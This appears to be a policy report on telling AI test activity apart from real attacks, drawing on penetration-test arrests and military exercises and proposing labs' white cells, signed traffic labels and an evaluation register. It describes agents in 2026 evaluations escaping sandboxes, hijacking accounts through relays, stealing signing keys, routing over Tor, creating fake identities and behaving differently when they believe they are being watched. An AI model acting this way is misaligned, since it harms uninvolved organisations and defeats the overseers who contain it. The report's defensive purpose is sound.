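Detection was very fast, but recognising the page as a test still took about two days. The DNC had no list of tests to check the page against. Michigan had presumably seen no need to ask permission to test its own people, but the page imitated a database that the national party defends. If Michigan had given Lord the page's address beforehand, Lord could have told Lookout that it belonged to a test, and no accounts would have been locked.

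Lord's message to the state parties on Wednesday amounted to a deconfliction query after the fact, whether or not he meant it as one, because it went to a group that should have included the test's owner. It is unclear whether the message prompted Michigan to come forward.

### The arrests in Iowa in 2019

Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security firm that Iowa's state court administration had hired. Associated Press (2019) reported a week after their arrests that the $75,000 contract provided for a physical test and named the Dallas County Courthouse among the targets. The courts' head of information technology had signed the contract. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), a state trooper came across the two men at another target building, verified their authorisation and let them continue.

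Two penetration testers entered the Dallas County Courthouse shortly after midnight on 11 September and set off an alarm. Goodin (2019), in *How a turf war and a botched contract landed 2 pentesters*, recounts that they hid from the first deputy, then came downstairs with their hands raised and presented a letter. The letter listed the names and mobile numbers of state employees who could confirm their story, according to Krebs on Security's *Iowa prosecutors drop charges against men hired to test their security* (2020). The deputies called at least one of these employees and were satisfied. The testers say the deputies told them they were free to go.

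Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived, said that the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that nobody had asked him, and had both men arrested (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). They spent 20 hours in jail on burglary charges before getting out on bail of $50,000 each. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespassing, then dropped them in January 2020.

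The sheriff had a point about jurisdiction. Associated Press (2019) reported that October that a law firm the courts hired to investigate had found the contract ambiguous about entering buildings after hours. It was also unclear whether the state courts had any authority over the parts of the building outside the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The investigators thought the biggest mistake was failing to consider the counties, which guard their own courthouses. The state court administration had already apologised to both counties' sheriffs in a statement that Security Boulevard's *The beans shall we say have been spilt* (2019) reproduced.

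The men went to jail even though the deputies already knew who they were and who had sent them. De Mercurio and Wynn say that Leonard did not tell the magistrate the state had hired them. They also say the magistrate later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known. The two men sued, and on 21 January 2026, shortly before the trial, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000.

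Through the deconfliction query, the deputies learned within minutes that the break-in was a test and whose it was. But a phone call to the client could not establish whether the client had the right to authorise it. Diaz (2026), the testers' lawyer, writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the courts had kept the test from law enforcement to make it realistic. The courts could have told the sheriff in confidence without telling the deputies. The ECB allows for this kind of limited disclosure by letting outside companies that run part of a bank's systems place a few people on the control team.

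Iowa's chief justice responded by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry at courthouses and requiring that sheriffs have a say in future contracts. The two testers say Iowa has since restricted the only kind of testing that had exposed the courthouses' weaknesses. When the charges were dismissed, Coalfire released a statement calling for clearer communication between all the parties, which would have been a less restrictive remedy.

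### What is left when an AI agent escapes

In both failures, someone had authorised a test, but someone else with a claim to the same system had not heard about it. An escaped agent is even further from an ordinary penetration test, because its target has not agreed to anything and the people running the test do not know where the agent is. The table goes through the parts of deconfliction with these differences in mind.

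| Part | In a penetration test | After an AI agent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | Covers the target | Does not cover the target |
| Scope list | Tells testers where to stop | Shows which connections should not exist |
| Source addresses | Known beforehand | May belong to machines or accounts the agent has taken over |
| Working hours | Rule out activity at other times | Narrow the search, though leftovers outlast the run |
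| Activity log | Settles the query | Can still settle it |
| Emergency contact | On the client's call list | Exists, but the affected organisation does not know it |
| Power to stop | Ends the test | Ends the run and leaves the damage |

Of the penetration testers' practices, the activity log carries over best to AI tests. Labs record an agent's commands automatically, so their transcripts are likely to be more complete than a human tester's manual notes. But the log should take each destination from the network traffic rather than the agent's description, because an agent can mistake a real company for a fictional one. The log also has to be searchable by details an outsider can see, such as an address or an account name. An index built during the runs would let a lab answer a query in minutes, without a mass search like Anthropic's.

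Even a good index can produce a false match. OpenAI reported in August that when GPT-5.6 Sol left AISI's test in July, it used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Anyone who traced that token would have found links to two labs' models. A lab should therefore answer "ours" only when the time and the action also match, as the insurer's control team does.

A scope list is still useful in AI tests, but its role is different because an evaluator cannot rely on instructions to keep an agent within bounds. AISI had told its agents which networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits, but it had not explained how they could and could not use the open internet. Irregular had given its agents the internal addresses of the simulated target, and a few of them targeted the real domain anyway. A human tester who is unsure about the scope can ask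 the client, but an agent will often just carry on.

An evaluator can enforce the list at the egress point instead, by blocking every connection to an address that is not on it. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet too. That is a fair objection to blocking everything, but it doesn't apply to recording which outside addresses each run contacted, and a deconfliction query needs that record.

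Unlike a covert penetration test, an AI evaluation has no reason to be kept secret from an uninvolved company, because nobody running it wants to find out whether that company will notice the agent. There is also little reason to keep it secret from the lab's own security staff. A control team that saw both the evaluation schedule and the security alerts could have told OpenAI's responders in July about the message board that their colleagues had already found.

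Such a team would also need a rule for when to pause. In the ECB's examples, the lead steps in when the defenders' response gets out of hand, without first having to decide whether the testers did anything wrong. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to pause a run as soon as its agent touches anything outside the scope, and to work out afterwards whether it mattered. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff instead let the scanning evaluation continue.

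### Contracts between labs and evaluators

If an outside evaluator runs the test, the log and the power to stop the test may be held by different organisations. The evaluator controls the environment and can see its network traffic, but the lab may be better able to read what the model wrote. Anthropic found the incidents that Irregular had missed in this way. The lab and the evaluator should therefore agree in their contract who monitors the run. The evaluator is the natural choice because a connection to an unknown address shows up immediately in network traffic, whereas someone has to read a transcript to notice a problem.

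Irregular has announced that it is expanding its manual review of what models do during evaluations and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions and agreeing on them with its customers. This process would provide rules of engagement for AI evaluations, and it might have exposed the misunderstanding over internet access. But two companies can agree on an assumption and both be wrong, as Irregular and Anthropic were. The agreement should include a check, such as trying to reach an outside server from inside the environment before each run.

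Irregular wants to re-check its fictional company names before every run as well, since somebody may register a matching domain at any time.

The ECB allows 24 weeks just to prepare a TIBER-EU test, whereas Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to put a model through thousands of simulations. Labs and evaluators cannot negotiate rules of engagement from scratch in that time. They could sign a standing agreement once and, for each run, fill in a single page listing the scope, the egress addresses, the start and end times and the people on call.

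Notification is the other gap, because a lab cannot answer a query correctly until its evaluator has told it what happened. In its August statement, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and what monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification it expects. It also said it would bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other labs to work on shared practices. Anthropic's published work since then has been more about detection, including the monitors it tested and the transcripts it gave to METR.

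An evaluator with several customers may also learn something from one lab's incident that is confidential but that another lab urgently needs to know. Irregular proposes that labs and evaluators agree ahead of time on a framework for sharing transcripts, which makes sense because transcripts can reveal a lot about an unreleased model. Irregular also waited for the labs concerned to publish their accounts before it published its own. That is reasonable for a blog post, but the contract should forbid the evaluator from waiting in this way before it informs the organisation that was hit.

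Whether the lab or the evaluator finds the incident first, it should be free to notify the affected organisation without the other's approval. The first notice can leave out the lab, since labs may worry that a hasty notice could name the wrong model or reveal a confidential project. It only needs to include a statement that the activity came from a test, the evaluator's name and phone number, and the addresses and accounts involved. The evaluator can then tell every lab whose models used the same environment.

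The same contract should cover how a lab responds when an outsider asks first whether an attack was a test. Until its evaluators have searched their logs, the lab can truthfully answer "ours" or "unknown", but not "not ours". The contract should therefore set a deadline for the evaluators to reply, preferably measured in hours.

Finally, each side should name someone who can stop every run at any time of day, and a deputy, as the ECB requires for the head of a control team. OpenAI's alert came on Sunday 19 July. An evaluator that cannot reach the lab on a Sunday should have the right to stop the test on its own.

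## How military exercises keep simulated events apart from real ones

Everyone in a military exercise knows about the exercise, whereas in a covert penetration test no one on the defending side except the control team knows that the attack is a test. But real events still happen during an exercise. A soldier lying in a ditch may be playing a casualty or may have broken a leg. Exercise staff avoid confusion by marking messages and by setting up a white cell, which knows which events are simulated.

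### What a white cell does

The white cell begins with a script, which US planners call the Master Scenario Events List. Each entry is an *inject*, a simulated event that the white cell feeds to the players at a set time, such as a phone call at 10:40 reporting that a hospital has lost power.

During the exercise, controllers release the injects and simulators play the people involved. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Exercise Plan* (2020), a US government template, gives reporters and next of kin as examples. All simulators answer to the exercise director and the senior controller. The program's handbook for controllers restricts players to the means of contact listed in an exercise directory, so that a player who calls "the hospital" reaches a simulator and doesn't alarm real hospital staff.

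Attackers in a cyber exercise improvise, so no script can list everything they will do, and the white cell has to follow both sides as they play. Under the US National Security Agency's *CDX White Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016), the white cell connects the defending teams with exercise headquarters, delivers injects on time and resolves the teams' concerns. *National Guard cyber teams and Adriatic+ partners participate in the largest regional*, a US military news report from DVIDS, describes a white team that also enforced the rules and evaluated the teams.

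Suppose a defender in such an exercise finds an unexplained login and asks the white cell whether it is part of the exercise. The white cell checks its injects and the red team's reports of its activity. If neither explains the login, the defender should treat it as a real intrusion. A gap in the red team's reports can therefore cause a false alarm, as can a gap in a penetration tester's log.

The white cell's leaders can also stop the exercise. Under the US handbook, the safety controller and the exercise director decide whether a real emergency warrants a pause. After the exercise, the staff review the results with the players. Anything suspicious after that is real, unless somebody has left part of the simulation running.

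### Marking messages and separating networks

A message may pass through several people, and the last of them can't see where it came from. Exercise messages therefore usually open with the word "exercise", often repeated, and callers in civil exercises say "this is an exercise". If a caller forgets to say so, someone may send a real ambulance to a simulated casualty. Real events need a marking too, because people in an exercise assume that bad news is simulated and may leave a real casualty untreated if the caller doesn't say it is real. US civil exercises use the phrase "real-world emergency" for this, and British and Commonwealth forces say "no duff".

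Cyber exercises add physical or virtual separation. Players work on a *cyber range*, a network built for practice, where all the attacks are simulated. Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, brought together more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations in 2026, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Its defenders spent more than a week learning their systems before two days of attacks on 22 and 23 April, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) reports. A neutral white team controls the exercise, while other staff run the range. Defenders can tell that an attack is part of the exercise from the network it arrives on, so nobody has to label every connection by hand, which would be impossible with thousands of people attacking and defending at once.

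AI labs use sandboxes for much the same purpose, but their agents got out of them. On three occasions in military history, people had to tell a simulation from reality when they could not rely on the two being kept apart.

### The false missile attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, tested new warning software in its bunker at Cheyenne Mountain. The test simulated a third world war and was supposed to run on an offline backup system, according to the US Space Force. But the simulated data reached the live displays. Warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way to North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces and in the Pentagon's command centre.

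In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Burr (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, and that the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data was transmitted for three minutes. NORAD needed eight minutes from the first false data to be confident that no attack was under way. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that after six minutes officials noted that satellite data had not confirmed an attack. Staff also checked with the radar sites, which detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD officers later told a US senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was probably false.

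Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. Burr calls this a distortion, because software being tested had moved into the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. After the false alarm, NORAD moved software testing to another site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

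NORAD could tell that a simulated missile wasn't real without finding out who was running a test, because a simulated missile leaves no trace on satellites or radar. But when an AI agent breaks into a company during a test, the break-in is real, so better sensors will only confirm it. To find out that it came from a test, the company needs the records kept by whoever ran the agent.

### A real hijacking during an exercise

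On 11 September 2001 NORAD was due to run an exercise called Vigilant Guardian, with a scenario about bombers from the former Soviet Union. At 8:37:52 Boston's civilian air traffic control centre phoned NORAD's northeastern sector to report a hijacked airliner and ask for fighters. The sector first asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said it was real, and the sector ordered two fighters to battle stations.

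The US government's 9/11 Commission investigated whether the exercise had delayed the response. NORAD's commander testified that it took "about 30 seconds" to adjust to the real situation. The Commission found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff than usual were on duty.

Most of the lost time had other causes. The military learned of the hijacking only nine minutes before the aircraft hit the World Trade Center. The hijackers had turned off the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, so the fighters took off without a target. oredigger61's *9-11*, a blog by a former member of the Commission's staff, adds that the exercise staff had sent no injects that morning, although the simulated radar feed was still on.

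The sector settled the question in seconds because it asked someone who had direct knowledge and whom it had reason to trust. But trusted callers can be wrong. At 9:21 the same control centre passed on a report that the first hijacked airliner was still flying and was heading towards Washington, when the plane had in fact crashed 35 minutes earlier. The sector sent up more fighters to intercept it, and the Commission never found out where the report came from. A deconfliction contact should therefore explain how it knows what it reports, especially when it is passing on what someone else said.

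### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were tense, and Soviet officers had little reason to trust the label "exercise" because their own government had used exercises in 1968 as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. Historians still dispute whether Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer was cover for a real attack.

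The evidence that Able Archer alarmed the Soviets comes largely from US intelligence. The National Security Archive (2025) has published a memo by Leonard Perroots, an American general who handled air force intelligence in Europe at the time. He reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert and was preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. A White House advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried by Able Archer" and that some of their forces appeared to be preparing to strike first or retaliate. The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four elements that earlier exercises lacked, and a British intelligence report mentions new message formats and simulated moves through successive alert levels. A Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984 described NATO's exercises of the previous year as hard to tell from preparations for a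 large attack.

The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*. He traces the story of a near-war mostly to one KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and argues that American beliefs about Soviet fear don't show what Soviet leaders thought. Documents from Eastern Europe suggest that the Warsaw Pact understood the exercise well. East German officers knew much of the scenario beforehand and noted that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. An East German spy at NATO reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, next met on 15 November and discussed only domestic business.

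Miles has the better evidence about the top leadership, though many Soviet archives remain closed. The air army's alert is harder to dismiss, and commanders in the field may have been more worried than Moscow was. On either account, the Warsaw Pact had no neutral party to ask, so it depended on a spy and on eavesdropping. These worked only because it had spent decades preparing to watch NATO. A company that hosts AI models has no spies in the labs whose agents might hit it, and it shouldn't need them to find out that an attack was a test.

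### Who could be the white cell when an AI agent escapes?

A white cell can say whether an event is simulated because it sees what both sides are doing. Players believe it because they accepted its authority before the exercise and it has no stake in who wins.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no single party could see both networks. OpenAI had the records of what its agents did, and Hugging Face had the traces they left. A cloud company may host both a test and its target, but it doesn't usually know which of its customers' programs are tests. A white cell for AI tests would therefore have to compare indicators supplied by the affected organisation with the records of the test runs.

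Each lab could have its own white cell, made up of a few people outside the evaluation team who know the test schedule, can search the logs and can stop a run. Alternatively, several labs and evaluators could share a white cell with its own staff. It would pass the indicators to its members, collect the results and give the affected organisation one answer.

| Question from the affected organisation | White cell inside one lab | White cell shared by several labs |
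|---|---|---|
| Whose agent was it? | Can answer only if it was the lab's own | Can name any member, or several |
| Did an outside evaluator run the test? | Can answer if the evaluator shares its logs with the lab | Can answer if the evaluator is a member |
| What did the agent take? | Can answer from transcripts | Has to ask the lab |
| Can you stop it? | Yes, if the run is still going | Only if members have given it that power |
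| If nobody finds a match, was it a criminal? | Cannot say | Cannot say, but a test becomes much less likely |

A search that finds no match tells a company more when it covers more tests. Suppose the company thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an escaped test or a criminal attack. One lab runs 20% of the tests that could have caused it, and a search of that lab's logs would identify 95% of intrusions caused by its own tests. If the lab finds no match, the probability that the intrusion came from a test falls only from 50% to about 45%. If a shared white cell covers 80% of tests and its members search equally well, finding no match lowers the probability to about 19%. Most of that 19% comes from organisations that haven't joined, such as a small firm testing an open-weight model.

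The main advantage of a shared white cell for Hugging Face would have been not having to guess which lab to call. The cell could have given the owner of the website in Irregular's faulty test a single answer naming several labs.

A white cell inside a lab is better placed than an outside one to do anything that requires access to the lab's systems. It can look up stolen credentials in the transcripts and stop the run without asking another organisation. It could also search the lab's logs whenever a company the lab deals with reports an AI-driven break-in. At OpenAI, such a search might have found the connection with Hugging Face by 17 July.

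Neutrality is harder to achieve. A lab's white cell works for the lab, which would be embarrassed to admit that the agent was its own and might have to pay for the damage. The affected organisation therefore has good reason to believe an admission, but less reason to believe an answer of "no match". A white cell shared by several labs would have less to lose, but the labs would probably fund it, and it would still depend on them to search their own records. They could reduce that dependence by giving it direct access to records of which outside addresses each run contacted. Labs would be more reluctant to hand over transcripts, but most queries wouldn't need them.

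Affected organisations also have secrets to protect. Every member that receives a query learns that somebody has had a break-in, and some members may compete with the company that sent it. The shared white cell should therefore remove the company's name and send out only the indicators and times. This will not always hide the company, since an account name or internal hostname can identify it.

Labs should set up their own white cells first, because a shared one could do little without people in each lab who can search the logs and stop runs. A shared white cell could then start as a small office that passes on queries. It would be most useful if evaluators joined too, since they often hold the only complete network logs.

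An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion won't ask whether it was a test. In a military exercise, controllers deal with a real emergency without waiting for a player to ask. A lab's white cell, the team that controls the test, should likewise watch for out-of-scope connections during each run and call the owner of any system the agent has attacked.

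## Marking test traffic with its owner's identity

If an agent's traffic carried the name and phone number of the organisation testing it, the organisation it hit could call them without having to search for a contact, which is where Hugging Face got stuck. The label would not help anyone detect an intruder. Internet researchers already label their traffic because they also send it to strangers.

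### How internet researchers label their probes

Researchers study the internet by sending *probes*, small packets of data, often to machines whose owners have not agreed to take part. Even a few probes can set off an alarm that somebody has to investigate. *Attribution of Internet Probes*, by Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, describes two ways to shorten that investigation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the proposal as RFC 9511, an informational document rather than a standard.

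One way to mark test traffic is to write a web address, an email address or a phone number into the packet's data, where anyone who has captured the packet can read it. The sender can instead put a short file called probing.txt at a fixed place on the sending machine. The investigator looks for the file at the packet's source address, or at the name listed for that address in *reverse DNS*, the directory that turns network addresses into names. The file gives a contact, the contact's preferred languages, an expiry date and a one-line description of the probes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does something similar when it scans British systems for vulnerabilities.

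Suppose a hosting company finds that a machine at an unfamiliar address has been guessing its customers' passwords. The company does a reverse DNS lookup and gets the name egress7.examplelab.org. A file at that hostname contains the words "Traffic from AI research systems" and a phone number that somebody answers at night, so the company has a contact within a minute.

The file is no use if many machines share one address, if the address keeps changing, or if the sender doesn't own it. A label inside the packet avoids these problems but can distort the measurement, because some equipment discards packets with unexpected data. The Linux kernel, for example, has dropped one kind of labelled packet since version 3.5. Using both the file and the label also lets the receiver check the label against the record for the address.

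Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman recommended similar practices in 2013 when they published ZMap, a tool that can scan nearly the whole internet from one machine in under an hour. They advised people who scan to choose reverse DNS names that explain the traffic, put up a web page about its purpose, and let network owners opt out. An AI lab can't promise that an escaped agent will respect an opt-out, but blocking connections from the lab's egress points to any organisation that asks would at least stop the agent from connecting directly.

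### Test files and testers' headers

Antivirus makers solved a related problem with the EICAR test file, which lets people check that their antivirus software works without handling a real virus. The file is a string of 68 characters that the makers agreed their products would report as if it were malicious, usually under a name that identifies it as the test file. Its specification allows only blank space after the string, and no more than 128 characters in total. This leaves no room to hide a virus, so the file is harmless whoever sends it and there is no point in forging it. A label on an AI agent's traffic doesn't show that the traffic is harmless, because the rest of it may be a real attack.

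Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find security flaws, are closer to the AI case. Many ask testers to include a *header*, a line of information sent with a web request. The header has a name such as X-Bug-Bounty and contains the tester's username, so the company can find the tester's requests in its logs and contact them if something breaks. But the header is plain text, so a criminal could add the same one.

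An attacker who copies a label may get a defender to ignore a real intrusion. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 intrusions are AI tests, all labelled, and that 2% of the other intruders copy the label. About 20 intrusions would then carry a forged label, so only one in five labelled intrusions would be a test. Vyncke and colleagues warn that a forged label may also bring false accusations and angry phone calls to the third party it names. They advise anyone who can't confirm a label to treat the traffic as if it had none.

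### How a signed request works

A digital signature makes a label much harder to forge. Only the sender's private key, which it keeps secret, can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key that the sender publishes. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, RFC 9421) sets out how to sign web requests this way, but leaves each application to decide how the receiver finds the public key.

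Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, supply that missing part for bots and AI agents. Their text is still an IETF draft. Applied to a lab, it would work like this:

1. The lab publishes its public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before a request leaves, the lab's software assembles the text to be signed. This includes at least the name of the site it is contacting, the directory's address, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key.
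3. The software signs the text and attaches three headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's address.
4. The receiver fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
5. The receiver assembles the same text from the request that arrived and checks the signature against it.

The sender assembles a text *t* and computes the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *t*). The receiver assembles its own version, *t′*, and runs Verify(public key, *t′*, *s*), which succeeds only if *t′* equals *t* and the two keys belong together. The sender signs selected parts of the request in a standard form, rather than the whole request as sent, because machines along the way may legitimately reorder its headers or convert it to another version of the web protocol.

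An attacker can put the lab's directory address in a request but can't produce a matching signature. The address alone therefore doesn't prove who sent the request, and Meunier and Major forbid receivers to base any policy on it until they have fetched the directory and checked the signature against it.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the lab's key signed those parts of the request, but not that the request is harmless or that anyone authorised it. That is roughly what an affected organisation needs from a label, because it learns whom to call without being given a reason to let the intruder stay.

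If the signature covers only the site's name, which is the draft's minimum, anyone who sees one signed request can reuse the signature on a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which still leaves plenty of time for an attack. A lab should also sign the page requested, the type of request and a digest of its content, so that nobody can attach the lab's signature to a malicious upload. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, was concerned that such signatures might be too weak for identifying bots, and asked the IETF to consider tying them to the encrypted connection that carries the request.

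A lab also cannot cancel a stolen key at once, because receivers may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copy of the directory. Agents have already stolen a different kind of signing key. According to OpenAI, on 13 July its agents extracted the key that Artifactory, its package service, used to sign administrators' access tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found that key among leftover files and used it to make themselves administrators again. A lab should keep the key for its labels on a separate machine that no agent can reach.

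A missing signature gives the receiver no information about who sent the traffic, because most web requests are unsigned and a lab's own agent may have bypassed the machine that signs its requests. If defenders come to expect labels on AI tests, they may wrongly conclude that an unlabelled intrusion can't be a test.

### Identifying the run as well as the lab

Knowing which lab an attack came from may not be enough to stop it quickly. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the company's name on a request would not have shown which run it came from.

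*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving agents identifiers, with an "agent card" for further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to individual instances, which are roughly single sessions with a model. Its basic identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the instance. The identifier can link to other information, such as past incidents and any other instances that the instance created. In an evaluation, the instance part could be a run number. The affected organisation would give the lab this number by phone, and the lab could open the right transcript and stop the run.

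An attacker might alter an identifier in transit, which encrypted connections protect against, or forge one in a lab's name, which signatures protect against. An attacker might also copy a genuine identifier onto a different agent. To prevent this, the lab has to bind the identifier to the message it accompanies. Even so, Chan and colleagues (2024) say investigators should not rely on an identifier as their only evidence, because an innocent user may not have the expertise to show that the system failed.

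*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains what identifiers would add to existing traces. Several internet users may share one network address, and an access token identifies its holder to only one service. A common identifier could show that the same agent had harmed several organisations, or connect an agent with the helpers it created. But the identifier is useful only if the organisations that receive it can recognise it, which no single lab can bring about.

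Labs may not want every website to know when they are testing a new model. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity behind a label and reveal it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The label would then consist of a code and the intermediary's address. A lab that doesn't mind being named could use the format in the IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which describes a public card listing an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys.

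### Would labels have helped in 2026?

The egress point is the natural place to add a label because the lab or evaluator controls it. The table shows how far a label added there would probably have travelled in four of the 2026 cases.

| Activity | Route | Who would have received the label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents misusing Hugging Face accounts, 26 May | OpenAI's web cache, later also a relay on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, until the agents used the relay |
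| OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, July | A hijacked program at Modal and other outside services | The owners of those services |
| AISI's agents on GitHub | Partly through Tor | GitHub, on direct connections only |
| Anthropic's model uploading a malicious package | An internet connection that nobody knew about | PyPI, if the environment labelled all outgoing traffic |

The May episode is the best example of how labels could help. The agents reached Hugging Face through the web cache, which OpenAI ran so that research programs could fetch web pages under central control. If the cache had signed its requests, Hugging Face would have had evidence weeks before the break-in that OpenAI's systems were misusing its users' access tokens, though somebody there would still have had to notice it.

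About an hour after their first requests, the agents began using their relay on Hugging Face's platform, and they soon used it to set up a second relay under another account. Hugging Face would have seen that traffic as coming from one of its own machines.

In July the label would have been lost earlier. When a hijacked server contacts someone else, it starts a new connection and doesn't copy the headers from the request it received unless somebody has programmed it to. The agents also avoided contacting the Hugging Face servers they had taken over. They left commands in a public dataset, which a script on the servers checked every five seconds. A label could still have survived in the logs of the program at Modal, if that program recorded headers. Investigators who trace an attack to an innocent party's machine should therefore also ask its owner for records of incoming requests.

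Tor removes a label even more thoroughly. It encrypts traffic in layers and passes it through several machines run by different people. AISI could have labelled the connection to the first machine, but GitHub would have seen only the connection from the last. An evaluator that depends on labels should block Tor, though it can't block every website that will fetch a page on someone's behalf.

Sinan Can Demir, the student who saw through AISI's agent, would not have seen a label in its web requests even if the label had reached GitHub, because users can see an account's name and profile but not its requests. He would have learned of the test from a note in the profile, but the agent created its own fake identities, so AISI had no chance to add one.

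The malicious package is a reason to label all outgoing traffic by default, since nobody sets up a label for a connection they don't know about. If Irregular's environments had done this, PyPI could have called Irregular or Anthropic on the day it removed the package. The systems that ran the package would not have seen the label, because it would have been attached to the upload traffic and not to the package file.

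Hugging Face's investigators found the Artifactory hostname, which nobody had intended as a label, even though the attack's route would have stripped most labels. The hostname helped only once they compared findings with OpenAI. A lab can make such accidental traces easier to interpret by naming its internal machines under a domain it publicly owns and putting an emergency contact on that domain's website. This takes almost no money or effort and still works when the agent has bypassed the egress point. For traces that don't contain a readable name, such as a stolen credential, investigators need a register to match them against.

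### Does a label spoil the test?

A label may change a test's result if the model sees the label. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of chats. Today's models are much more capable and probably need fewer clues.

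This ability matters because a label that the model can see could make the model look safer than it is. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found evidence that models secretly break rules less often when they believe they are being evaluated.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the opposite can happen too. Anthropic's models kept attacking real companies while reasoning that they were in a simulation. AISI found mixed evidence on how far its agent had believed the same thing, and could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. A label reading "AI safety test" could make a model behave better by leading it to expect that someone will judge its conduct, or worse by leading it to think that its victims are fictional.

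How much this matters depends on what the test measures. A capture-the-flag exercise measures what the model can do, and the model already knows that somebody has set it a challenge, so a label reveals little. A label could more easily distort a test of whether the model will stay within its limits. In a new evaluation of that kind, OpenAI found that its models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure over 100 times less often when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Adding those is a much larger change than adding a header, but the result shows how strongly such tests can depend on a model's surroundings.

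The lab can keep the label out of the model's instructions and have a gateway add it after the request has left the sandbox. For encrypted web traffic, the gateway has to decrypt each request, add the signed header and encrypt it again. It can't add the header to a password guess sent to a database, because that traffic has no web headers. A reverse DNS name still works in that case, because it is tied to the IP address and leaves the traffic unchanged.

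A capable agent may find the label anyway. Some public software-testing websites show visitors the headers of their own requests. OpenAI's agents used one of these in July to relay requests. They also captured credentials by "bearer reflection", which generally means getting a server to send back a credential that another system has attached to a request. The same method would reveal a header added by a gateway.

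A label is safer if it reveals little when the model sees it. The label could give the lab's name and a run number without mentioning a test, and the lab could put labels in the same format on all its agents' traffic, including traffic from ordinary use. The model would then learn only who runs it, which it usually knows already. The affected organisation could identify the lab from the label, but would have to call the lab to find out whether the run was a test.

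Labels can also affect a test through the websites the agent visits. Some sites may block labelled bots or refuse their requests until they are signed. A real attacker would avoid this by leaving its traffic unlabelled, so if the test is meant to show what such an attacker could achieve, the label would make the model seem less capable. A lab can check for both effects by running the same evaluation with and without labels, using copies of websites in a sealed environment. If the results differ, it can leave the header off that evaluation and rely on reverse DNS and its own logs of outgoing connections.

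## A register of active evaluations

A label on an agent's traffic helps only if it reaches the affected organisation. If it doesn't, investigators have only traces such as a stolen credential or a network address. They could check these against a register of active evaluations, in which labs and evaluators would record each hacking test they run.

No register of this kind, either operating or formally proposed, had come to light by December 2026, so the design below is new and untested. Existing schemes with similar names serve other purposes. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes a catalogue of evaluation code, to which contributors submit a short file with a link to the code. Readers can use it to learn how a test works, but not who is currently running it.

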